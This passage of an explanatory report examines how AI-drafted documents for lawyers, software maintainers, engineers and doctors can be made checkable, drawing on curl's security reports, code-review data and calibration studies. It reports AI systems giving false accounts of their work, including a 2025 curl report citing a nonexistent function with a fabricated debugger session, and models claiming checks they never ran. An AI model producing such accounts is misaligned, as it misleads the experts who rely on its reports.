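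The warning should be specific enough to act on. For example, it could say: "The other side may be able to get this conversation. If you have a lawyer, ask them before you type anything about the case, and don't paste in their advice." The lawyer may then tell the client to go ahead. Baker Donelson advises that protection is strongest when counsel directs the work, and recommends tools whose contracts bar the provider from training on or disclosing what users type. But the Colorado court acknowledged that similar conditions rule out most cheap consumer chatbots, the ones that people who can't afford a lawyer will use.

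Legal aid intake systems have an advantage because the office itself asks for the information. The Stanford team treats these conversations as privileged, like an interview with a human intake worker. The team wrote this before Heppner, but Rakoff's remark about lawyer-directed AI use gives it some support.

A warning may also lead someone who faces eviction without a lawyer to stop typing and get no help at all, although courts have been most willing to protect people in that position. The chatbot could ask whether the user has a lawyer and adjust the warning to the answer. None of the studies of intake systems tested such a warning.

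### A chronology in place of a strategy

The chatbot can also write a dated chronology without analysis, which would do less harm if an opponent got the document. For a tenant, it might begin with "Hearing on 9 April, according to the court letter", followed by "14 January: I texted the landlord about mould" and "2 March: I found an eviction notice on the door". The next deadline comes first because the lawyer may have to act on it the day they receive the document.

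A chronology suits the lawyer as well. It resembles the fact summary that legal aid staff found useful, and the lawyer can check most entries against a letter, a text message or the client's memory. An opponent who reads it will learn little beyond what they could find out by questioning the client under oath, but a strategy analysis might reveal which argument the client fears most. The client can still explain a theory of the case to the lawyer in person, where privilege normally covers the conversation.

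In Warner, the court gave the plaintiff's analysis and mental impressions the stronger protection reserved for opinions. A plain list of facts has a weaker claim to that extra protection. In some courts, an opponent may therefore be more likely to get a chronology than a strategy, although the chronology does less damage if they get it.

A chronology can also contain damaging facts. The Texas Lawbook describes a business owner who uses a language model to write an account of an accident and admits this under questioning. The account then becomes central to the other side's case. An opponent can also use an honest mistake in the first account, such as a wrong time, to attack the client's later testimony. The chatbot should therefore keep "about three o'clock, I think" as the client wrote it and not change it to "15:00". It should also leave out any admission of fault it has inferred.

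Some lawyers would reject even this. JD Supra's *Pause Before You Prompt* advises clients not to use AI to record information or do legal analysis unless their attorney directs it. A chatbot can still help within that limit by supplying only a blank form, with headings for dates, people, documents and deadlines, which the client fills in by hand. Rakoff distinguished Heppner's documents from confidential notes that a client writes for a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with Claude. Notes on a paper form would avoid that problem. But the client would lose the follow-up questions that bring out missing facts, so the form would have to include questions about facts that clients commonly omit.

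### What neither measure can protect

If a client asks a chatbot how to hide a payment and then requests a neutral list of dates, an opponent who obtains the chat will see both requests. The Florida hotel wanted chats for this kind of evidence of the defendant's intent. A warning also can't protect what the user typed last month, or help a relative who uses another chatbot and never sees it.

The wording of a document also cannot keep it out of a search. Agents found Heppner's documents in his home, under a warrant whose validity his lawyers did not challenge. Most people preparing for a medical appointment have no lawsuit in mind. If the 61-year-old with swollen ankles later sues over a missed stomach bleed, the chat about ibuprofen may become evidence, and the patient could hardly claim to have written it for litigation.

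## What does engineering review show about making work checkable?

Software developers have long used bug reports written by laypeople to work out failures they didn't see themselves. Research on these reports goes back much further than research on chatbots, and it compares what developers need with what users supply.

### What developers need from a bug report

Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues (2010), in *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, surveyed developers and bug reporters from Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, three large open-source projects. They asked developers which items in a report had helped them most, and reporters which items they had supplied. After removing inconsistent answers, they had responses from 130 developers and 215 reporters.

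Developers most valued steps to reproduce, a list of actions that makes the program fail again, followed by stack traces and test cases. A stack trace is the program's record of which functions were running when it failed, and a test case is a small input or piece of code that triggers the failure. With steps or a test case, the developer can watch the failure happen instead of relying on the user's description.

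The reporters knew what developers needed. Their ranking of the most useful items had a correlation of 0.839 with the developers' own ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But what the reporters had supplied had almost no correlation with what developers needed. Few had included stack traces or test cases, which reporters found among the hardest items to provide. Each reporter had filed at least 25 reports, so a first-time user would probably supply even less.

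Telling users what information to include isn't enough if they can't get it. Zimmermann and colleagues wanted better tools for collecting this information, and built a prototype, CUEZILLA, that rated new bug reports and suggested what to add. A chatbot could go further by telling the user where to find the error log and asking for the steps to reproduce the bug one at a time.

Missing information was by far the most common problem. One developer wrote that "the biggest causes of delay are not wrong information, but absent information". Errors in the steps to reproduce were also among the most serious problems, because they can mislead developers. Stack traces rarely contained errors because users copied and pasted them. For the same reason, a chatbot that reads a haemoglobin value from a photo should attach the photo.

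### AI-written security reports at curl

The curl project has received security reports written by AI systems. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about 30 billion installations. Anyone can report a security flaw, and from 2019 the project paid a bounty for genuine ones. By 2026, bounties ranged from $500 to $10,000.

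*The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (Stenberg, 2024) describes people who gave some of curl's code to a chatbot and submitted its output as a vulnerability report. Many more such reports arrived in 2025. By July, about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-generated text, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). In earlier years, about one report in six was genuine, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg. AI probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since Stenberg also complained of poor reports that he couldn't trace to a chatbot.

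Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. Some of them had perhaps three hours a week to work on curl.

A May 2025 report claimed a flaw in how curl handles HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. It included the details a developer would want, such as a description of the setup, a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. But the function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg told his audience that he had wasted far too much time on it.

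That month, he began asking every reporter whether they had used AI. In the announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), he warned those who said yes to expect a stream of follow-up questions and promised to ban anyone who sent slop. Brockmeier reports that people admitted using AI in three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. An honest answer brought extra work and suspicion, and a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. If a chatbot labels its own document as AI-written, disclosure depends less on the honesty of the person who passes it on, though the label may also affect how an expert reads the text.

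The project finally removed the money. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

### Better reports in the same style

At first the number of reports fell. In late February, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the flood of reports had mostly stopped, though he wondered whether a change of reporting website had also helped. The project returned to its old website, HackerOne, on 1 March.

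Reports then surged again, but most were good. By April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and curl was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024 (Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*). More of the rest than before described ordinary bugs worth fixing. Nearly all the reporters had used AI.

Ending the bounty had removed one reason to send in guesses, and the AI tools had improved at about the same time, so curl's figures can't separate the two causes. But developers from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. Those projects had not all just cancelled a bounty, so this poll, which he calls unscientific, suggests that better tools explain much of the improvement.

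The style of the reports changed much less than their accuracy. In 2025 they were polished, detailed and too long. In autumn 2026, Stenberg still complains in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* of reports that run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, although he finds them "typically accurate and correct". A developer who judged reports by appearance would have trusted too many in 2025, and one who had learned to distrust that appearance would have dismissed good reports a year later. A doctor or lawyer can't judge accuracy by layout either, though a clear layout makes the facts quicker to check.

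A reproducer, which is a script or set of instructions that triggers the fault, is more useful because a developer who runs it sees the result directly. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's work, but Stenberg reports that AI tools now often supply good ones. The fake report from 2025 also contained a proof of concept, but its debugger output was only text, which a model can write without running anything. A chatbot can likewise write "I checked this dose against the guideline" without checking, so it should give the guideline's name, date and page instead.

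The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires a reproducer in every security report. Reporters must also state any special conditions the bug depends on. They must list the affected versions too, because many reports describe bugs that developers have already fixed. If nobody can reproduce an issue, the kernel developers do not count it as a security bug.

That rule would be too strict for medicine. Breathlessness that comes and goes can be real even if the patient breathes normally in the doctor's office. But the document can give the conditions, such as "after one flight of stairs, not when walking on the flat", so the doctor can watch the patient climb stairs.

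### Accurate reports can still overload the expert

A reproducer shows that a fault exists but not how much it matters. In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with reproducers and in many cases suggested fixes. The curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the facts backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the weakness it described. The project had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which partly explains why so few were confirmed. Still, the scanner was much better at finding faults than at judging their importance. Stenberg adds that human reporters also struggle to judge severity, and the developers in the 2010 survey rarely used the severity ratings that users supplied.

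A chatbot could make the same mistake with a blood test by correctly reporting a value just outside the normal range and then calling it alarming. If the document gives the value and the laboratory's range, the doctor can judge how much the result matters without first having to discount the chatbot's description.

Good reports can also wear experts out. One day in May 2026, curl received 18 security reports, as many as it used to get in two months (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*). In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost all his days on such reports and worrying about his colleagues. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports for all of July. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg (2026) says this was possibly their best decision in a long while. Since late October, they have handled less serious flaws in public so that more people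 can help.

For a family doctor too, even an accurate document takes up part of a short appointment, and the doctor can't know it is accurate before reading it.

A kernel contributor who commented on Stenberg's May post recommends that reports include a short summary and a proposed fix, and leave out conjecture. The contributor adds that AI reports are hard to put aside for later because they list disastrous consequences in a convincing tone. Stenberg thinks a good report opens with a paragraph in which a person briefly explains the problem, followed by the full report. The curl project tells contributors to verify anything an AI tool finds and then write the report themselves.

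Most patients can't verify a chatbot's medical reasoning, so they can't follow all of that advice, but they can write the opening lines. A doctor can read "I get breathless on the stairs, my ankles are swollen, and I want to know if it's my heart" in a few seconds and know what the patient wants from the visit.

### What reviewers do when there is more to check

Developers also check each other's work. An author submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 to 44 a month, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

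The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers apparently had a limited capacity for careful reading that did not grow with their workload. Automated reviewers took on more of the work, and by the end they covered about 84% of pull requests.

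It is unclear whether quality suffered. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The changes may have been good, or the automated reviewers may have caught the mistakes. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects and any long-term damage to the code. A reviewer may also read a simple change carefully and approve it without comment.

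The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Larger changes take longer to read, but size doesn't fully explain the slower reviews. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month. After adjusting for size, the AI-written ones still took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, so reviewers probably spent the extra time reading and discussing the changes rather than waiting for corrections. The AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways the researchers didn't measure.

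Work is easier to review in separate pieces. The curl project asks contributors to submit each fix separately, because a reviewer who receives 11 fixes in one patch and rejects ten has to extract the remaining one. A paragraph that blends several medical claims causes the same problem. If each claim has its own line, the doctor can accept the remark about amlodipine and ankle swelling and cross out the theory about a stomach bleed.

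A description may also not match the work it describes. Brockmeier reports that Stenberg finds AI tools good at noticing when a comment in curl's code doesn't match the code beside it, a task that bores people. Similarly, a second model could compare a handoff document with the conversation before the patient prints it, and flag mismatches such as "occasionally" in the document where the patient said "most days".

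### When an engineer may sign someone else's work

In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals structural drawings and calculations takes professional responsibility for them. State licensing rules generally allow engineers to seal only work they did themselves or had in "responsible charge", which usually means direct control and personal supervision. An engineer who glances at a stranger's finished design and seals it breaks this rule even if the design is sound.

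Some states have rules for how an engineer can take over another engineer's work. In Florida, a successor engineer who wants to reuse sealed documents must be able to prove that they have recreated all of the original work, including calculations, site visits and research, though they don't have to redraw the plans.

A chatbot has no licence, so its draft has even less standing than the documents the Florida rule covers. A homeowner can't expect an engineer to approve the draft just because it looks right. The draft can still help if it makes the engineer's own calculation quicker.

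Engineers write their calculations for colleagues and building officials to check. A checkable calculation package states what the structure has to do and lists the assumptions, loads, dimensions and materials. It names the building code or design standard and its edition, and it shows each formula with its inputs and units. The checker can then repeat any step without asking the author what a number means.

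### A deck beam drafted by a chatbot

Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot to design a beam for a wooden deck. The beam rests on a post at each end and carries one side of the deck, while the house carries the other. The homeowner takes this draft to an engineer:

| Entry | Chatbot's draft | How the engineer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | Two southern pine 2×10 boards, grade No. 2, side by side; each measures 1.5 by 9.25 inches | Look at the grade stamp in the homeowner's photo |
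| Distance between posts | 10 feet, measured by the homeowner | Measure it |
| Width of deck the beam carries | 5 feet, half the distance from the house to the beam | Look at the sketch |
| Load | 50 pounds per square foot: 40 for people and furniture, 10 for the deck itself | Compare it with the local building code |
| Bending strength of the wood | 1,050 pounds per square inch, from a 2005 design table | Look it up in the edition now in force |
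| Result | Bending stress of 877 pounds per square inch; passes | Recalculate it |
| Not checked | Sagging, shear, posts, footings, attachment to the house | Check separately |
| Not asked | Hot tub, heavy planters, snow | Ask the homeowner |

The engineer first works out the load on each foot of the beam:

w = 50 × 5 = 250 pounds per foot

For an evenly loaded beam with a support at each end, the greatest bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam, is

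M = wL² / 8 = 250 × 10² / 8 = 3,125 foot-pounds = 37,500 inch-pounds

where L is the distance between the posts. The section modulus, S, measures how well the shape of the beam resists bending. For two boards of width b and depth d, it is

S = 2 × bd² / 6 = 2 × 1.5 × 9.25² / 6 = 42.8 cubic inches

The bending stress is M / S = 37,500 / 42.8, or about 877 pounds per square inch. The chatbot's arithmetic is correct, and the result is below its limit of 1,050.

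But the limit is out of date. The US lumber industry lowered its design values for southern pine in 2013, and for this size and grade the figure fell from 1,050 to 800, so the beam fails by about 10%. The engineer can find the mistake within minutes because the draft gives both the number and the year of the table. If the draft had included only the conclusion that the beam was strong enough, the engineer could still have calculated that it wasn't. But they wouldn't have known why the chatbot's answer was different, and might have wasted time looking for an error in their own work.

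The engineer can also test a remedy by changing one input. With the posts nine feet apart, the stress falls to about 710 pounds per square inch, below the lower limit. The "not asked" row could matter more than these figures, because a full hot tub can weigh far more than the people and furniture the draft allows for. A chatbot could provide the calculation as a spreadsheet, so the engineer can change the load and see the new result.

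Recalculation checks only what is in the draft. It won't reveal that the homeowner measured the wrong gap or that the wall behind the deck is rotten, so the engineer may still have to visit the house.

Parts of a medical document can be made checkable in the same way. A haemoglobin value needs its unit, because some laboratories report grams per litre and others grams per decilitre, and the two numbers differ by a factor of ten. Writing "two 200 mg tablets, three times a day" lets the doctor confirm a daily ibuprofen total of 1,200 mg and check the tablet strength against the packet. But there is no formula for deriving a diagnosis from swollen ankles, ibuprofen use and low haemoglobin, so the doctor can check the facts behind the chatbot's suggestion but has to make the diagnosis independently.

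## How should uncertainty be stated for two different readers?

The engineer could check the deck beam quickly partly because the chatbot's draft listed what it had not checked or asked. A medical document needs a similar list, but it has two readers with different needs. The doctor wants to know what to settle during the appointment. The patient reads the page earlier, often alone, and may take "heart failure is possible" as bad news when a doctor would see it as one item on a list.

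A document about the 61-year-old's swollen ankles could be uncertain in four ways:

- A fact may be missing, such as the date of the blood test.
- A fact may be doubtful, such as "about three weeks", which the patient gave from memory.
- Several explanations may fit the same facts, as amlodipine and heart failure both fit the swelling.
- The model may be wrong about medicine, for example about how often amlodipine makes ankles swell.

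A doctor who reads "The swelling is probably due to amlodipine" can't tell why the answer is uncertain. The patient's facts may fit heart failure almost as well as amlodipine, in which case the doctor needs a test. Or the uncertainty may be about whether amlodipine causes swelling at all, which the doctor only has to check in a drug reference.

Software can't convert a model's own probabilities into a patient's odds of disease. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, distinguish the probability a model gives its next word from the pre-test probability, a patient's chance of having a disease before a test. Models can also miss that a case is undecided. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best off-the-shelf model recognised diagnostic uncertainty in hospital records with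 only 5.7% accuracy. Extra training raised the models' accuracy to between 59% and 66%.

A general disclaimer covers all four kinds of doubt without showing where any of them applies. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested one that begins "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". That is sound advice about any answer, so it doesn't help the reader tell whether a page contains mistakes. A specific statement such as "The photo of the blood test has no date" is shorter and gives the doctor something to act on.

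### What "likely" and "rare" mean to different people

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople interpret words such as "rare" and "common". The average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and that of "common" from 34% to 71%. On European drug labels, "common" means that a side effect affects between 1% and 10% of people, and "rare" means that it affects fewer than one in 1,000. A chatbot that copies "common" from a drug leaflet could therefore lead a patient to overestimate the risk many times over.

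Doctors also disagree about how much certainty a term expresses. In *Communication in radiology*, 56 radiologists and 50 of the physicians who read their reports ranked terms of certainty. Agreement within each group was low, with kappa values between 0.10 and 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

People agree more closely on the meaning of some probability words than others. According to *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, readers usually take "likely" to mean 60% to 80%, but context can change this considerably.

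Some professions have tried to fix the meanings of probability phrases. ICD 203, a standard for US intelligence analysts, defines "likely" as 55% to 80%. *Verbal probabilities* asked people what seven of the standard's phrases meant to them. Their answers matched the standard almost perfectly for "roughly even chance" but less well for "likely" and "unlikely". They also read the strongest phrases as weaker, giving "almost no chance" a higher probability than the standard does and "almost certainly" a lower one. A patient who reads "almost no chance of cancer" may therefore worry more than the writer intended.

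Radiology provides more evidence that a scale can help. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* compared the wording of scan reports with fixed thresholds of certainty. The share of reports that left the diagnosis open fell from 15.5% to 12.0% without anyone looking at the scans again, so some of the apparent doubt had come from loose wording. Patients whose reports expressed more certainty were also more likely to have appendicitis. *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis* describes similar results for prostate cancer, though radiologists' voluntary use of such scales rose only modestly to moderately.

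A scale can also replace a phrase that frightens patients. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* gives the example of a simple ovarian cyst. The radiologist can assign the cyst to a category that means it is almost certainly benign, with a risk of important cancer below 0.5%, instead of writing "cancer cannot be excluded".

That number is useful because it comes from what happened to other patients with similar cysts. A chatbot usually has no such record for people who have swollen ankles, take ibuprofen and have low haemoglobin. If it used the radiologists' scale, its guess would look like a measured risk. Most laypeople prefer numbers, alone or with words, as they did in 10 of the 12 groups in the review of health terms. So the document should give a number when a published source supplies one, and otherwise describe what is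 unknown.

### Can a model's percentages be trusted?

Suppose a chatbot marks ten statements "80% sure" and six are correct. A calibrated model would get about eight right, so this one looks overconfident by 20 percentage points. Ten statements are too few to be certain of that, because a calibrated model would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time.

The Brier score measures both accuracy and calibration. It is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the statement is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. The ten statements score

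(6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.28

If the chatbot had written "50% sure" every time, it would have scored 0.25. A doctor would have been better off without the 80% figures.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used this score to test 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several did worse than a baseline of random guesses with calibrated confidence, even though their answers were reasonably accurate. Patients who choose the best model therefore don't necessarily get the most reliable percentages. Small models of the kind that run on a laptop are worse still. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, when simply asked for a percentage, they state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

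Good calibration wouldn't be enough for an audit. If the chatbot had written "60% sure" beside all ten statements, it would have been perfectly calibrated, because six were correct, but the doctor wouldn't know which four were wrong. To help the doctor find them, the chatbot has to give its correct statements higher confidence than its wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct statement has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

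*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that models usually score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling open problems in geometry, then try 87 of them. Its estimates had an AUC of 0.714, a similar result on a much harder task.

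Scores like these make confidence a helpful guide to what to check first but a poor guide to what to leave out. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, a model would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. A handoff document that left out everything the model doubted would lose many facts the doctor needs. It is better to keep a doubtful statement and put the reason for the doubt beside it.

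### What readers infer from the wording

Most readers never see a model's internal confidence and have to judge from its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) calculated models' confidence from the probabilities behind their answers, then showed the answers and explanations to people in the US and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models' confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the readers' judgements reached only about 0.6.

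Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long paragraph about stomach bleeding could likewise make a weak theory look well supported.

Steyvers and colleagues found that readers judged a model's answers better when "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" matched the model's confidence. They tested this afterwards by keeping only the responses where the wording happened to match. The matched wording did not help people choose more correct answers themselves, probably because most knew too little about the subject to find a better one. A doctor who doubts a statement can do more about it. The models tested are old, but readers would have the same trouble judging a newer model's answers if its prose still sounded equally sure throughout.

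In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee family doctors in Germany described models that sounded very certain and revealed their limits only when challenged. A doctor reading a printout can't challenge the model, so the software could do so before the model writes the document, by asking it what would make each explanation wrong.

### Hedges and highlights

Some ways of expressing doubt change how people act on an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than "There is uncertainty, but...". Participants answered yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. When half of the AI's answers had first-person hedges, participants agreed with it 75% of the time instead of 81%, and their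 accuracy rose from 64% to 73%. But people who worked without the AI scored 74%, so the hedges only offset the harm from using a very inaccurate system.

A doctor who reads "I'm not sure when the swelling started" in a handoff document may think the patient wrote it when the chatbot did. The document should name the chatbot when the doubt is the chatbot's, and put the patient's doubts in quotation marks.

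Marking the uncertain parts of an answer can backfire. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions and an AI answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

Shading each word according to its probability raised people's agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People checked less when each step had a score, opening links in 32% of cases instead of 56%. No format made their answers more accurate. People may have taken the detailed scores as a sign that someone had already checked the work. As for the shading, a word can have a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well, even when the model's confidence in the fact is high.

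Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) also found small effects. They showed 5,151 US chatbot users one answer each, some with a confidence label or percentage. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and of low-confidence answers at 3.62. Low confidence could be shown as just 30%, so many readers apparently gave it little weight.

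Readers may not know what a percentage measures. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, some people took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked. A handoff document should therefore state a percentage in a full sentence, such as "of 100 people who take this dose, about five get swollen ankles", and give its source.

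None of these experiments tested doctors, who know more and have less time. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced reliance on wrong answers but led people to reject more correct ones. A doctor could likewise dismiss a good medication list because the page around it is full of warnings. It is probably safest to state each doubt on the same line as the claim it affects and to name the problem. The doctor can then doubt the date of a blood test without doubting the haemoglobin value.

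### What happens when another AI summarises the document

The doctor may not read the patient's page, because a clinic could scan it into the record, where an AI tool condenses it with everything else. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested what happens to phrases such as "possible pneumonia" when a model rewrites a clinical text. They had three small or mid-sized models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic summarise 1,200 documents for a clinician and rewrite them for a patient.

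The models left out at least about half of the conditions. Of those they kept, only 34% to 46% retained their original level of certainty, and 38% to 45% became flat assertions. The models rarely added doubt. Instructing them to preserve hedges helped, but the best result was still only 62.5%.

These figures may overstate the loss. Software picked out the phrases, and it was right in 82% of the cases that two of the researchers checked. About a third of the phrases were plain denials, such as "no evidence of", rather than hedges. Still, almost all the errors were towards greater certainty, and the same bias could turn "possible stomach bleed" into "stomach bleed" in the doctor's summary.

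Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci found the opposite problem in a November 2026 study, *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*. They use the term "diagnostic overcall" for a hedge that survives when it should never have been there. For example, a doctor may write "recurrence unlikely" only because the patient keeps asking about cancer, and an AI tool may then list recurrence as a diagnosis under consideration.

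Liu and colleagues tested whether such a mistake spreads. They took the records of 300 hospital stays and had one model add an unsupported "possible" diagnosis to a note, then had other models summarise the record. The main summarising model repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when the condition often accompanies the patient's illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%.

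The diagnosis almost always stayed "possible", and at most 0.6% of summaries stated it as confirmed. The models had clear instructions to keep every hedge, which may explain why they did much better than those that Du and colleagues tested. But the error could still cause harm when it was hedged. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and judged that 14 of the added diagnoses lacked support. Seven of those had reached the summary, and five of the seven would probably have led to unnecessary tests or changes in care. The usual scores for summary quality did not reveal the problem.

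If a chatbot adds "cancer cannot be excluded" as a guard against blame, the phrase could start a search for cancer weeks later, after the patient and doctor have forgotten the page it appeared on. The chatbot should record a worry as the patient's question ("Could this be cancer?") unless the facts support the diagnosis.

Conversational hedges, such as a patient's "about three weeks, I think", may be the easiest to lose in a summary. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese videos tended to lose them, while formal hedges became relatively more prominent. Nobody appears to have tested it, but a separate line such as "The start date is the patient's estimate" might survive better, because a summariser would have to drop a whole statement rather than one small word.

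### Does hedging alarm the patient or bury the point?

Uncertainty can frighten people, as it did the patient in the Boston study who saw cancer on AMIE's list. Models may already soften their answers for this reason. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. Leaving out probabilities may be kind in a conversation, but the most worried patients would then take less informative documents to their doctors.

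In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice. People may feel differently when the advice concerns their own heart. In the experiment, people lost more trust when an answer marked as confident turned out to be wrong.

Patients can probably cope better with a doubt if they are also told what can be done about it. "Heart failure cannot be ruled out" only gives a patient something to fear, whereas "the doctor can check your heart with a blood test" expresses the same doubt and offers a way to settle it.

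A single version in plain words works for both readers, since a doctor loses nothing by reading "black stools" instead of "melaena". It also avoids two problems with writing a cautious version for the doctor and a gentler one for the patient. When Du and colleagues asked models to rewrite clinical text for patients, the models preserved uncertainty less well than when they summarised it for clinicians. The patient might also bring the wrong version to the doctor.

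The risk of burying the point is harder to deal with. If every sentence contains "may" or "possibly", the doctor will stop noticing them. The document should give a doubt its own line only if resolving it could change what the doctor or the patient does next. Models may misjudge which doubts meet that test, just as Anthropic's scanner found real faults in curl but misjudged their importance. Smaller doubts should therefore stay beside the facts they concern, so that a doctor can still find one the chatbot wrongly rated as minor.

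### The lines for the swollen ankles

For the 61-year-old, the uncertainty lines could look like this:

| Kind of doubt | Line in the document | Finding that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | "The photo of the blood test has no date." | The laboratory's record. If the result is old, the haemoglobin may be different now. |
| Missing fact | "The patient has not looked for black stools, which can be a sign of bleeding." | Black, sticky stools would make bleeding more likely. |
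| Doubtful fact | "The swelling began 'about three weeks' ago, from memory." | The prescription record. If a doctor started or increased amlodipine shortly before the swelling, amlodipine becomes a more likely cause. |
| Competing explanations | "Amlodipine, ibuprofen and heart failure can each make ankles swell. More than one may apply." | A blood test for natriuretic peptides, which rise when the heart is under strain. A normal result would make heart failure much less likely. |
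| Competing explanations | "The low haemoglobin could come from slow bleeding caused by ibuprofen, or from something else." | Low iron stores would fit slow bleeding. An equally low haemoglobin from before the patient took ibuprofen would count against ibuprofen as the cause. |
| Model's own knowledge | "The patient did not give the amlodipine dose, and the chatbot did not look up how often each dose causes swelling." | The dose on the packet and the entry in a drug reference. |

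The lines contain no percentages because nobody has measured how often this chatbot is right about patients like this one. Each finding serves the same purpose as a contingency statement in a hospital handoff. The table omits breathlessness when lying flat only because the document already marks it "not asked".

The patient can settle some of these doubts before the appointment by finding the original test result, bringing both medicine packets and checking for black stools. The line about stools needs one more sentence for the patient: "If you see them, get urgent medical help and don't wait for your appointment."

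## How can the expert trace each statement to its source?

The sentence "The low haemoglobin is probably due to ibuprofen" combines a laboratory result, something the patient said and the chatbot's own guess. Unless the document marks the source of each statement, the doctor has to work out where each part came from before checking it.

### What each origin needs

The AI should put the patient's words in quotation marks and include any question they answered, so the doctor can confirm them with the patient. This includes anything the patient repeats from someone else. For example, "My heart was fine last year" is a memory of a test result, and only the result itself would count as a document. Many chatbots also use earlier conversations, so a remark from one needs the date the patient typed it.

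When an AI system takes a statement from a supplied document, it should give the document's name, its date and the page or line. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026), hospital staff rated AI summaries of what patients had entered in a cancer-care app. They gave some of their lowest ratings to summaries that seemed out of date because nothing showed which dates the data covered. The researchers work for the app's maker, which had little reason to publicise this fault.

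*When fluency outpaces provenance* sets out three questions about a published source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for what the reader wants to do. A working link shows only that the source exists. If the document also prints the supporting passage, the doctor can check whether it supports the claim without opening the source. But citations usually point to a whole web page, paper or guideline section, according to *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), and readers often treat the presence of a citation as proof. The doctor has to judge whether the source is good enough, for example by deciding whether a trial in healthy 40-year-olds applies to this patient.

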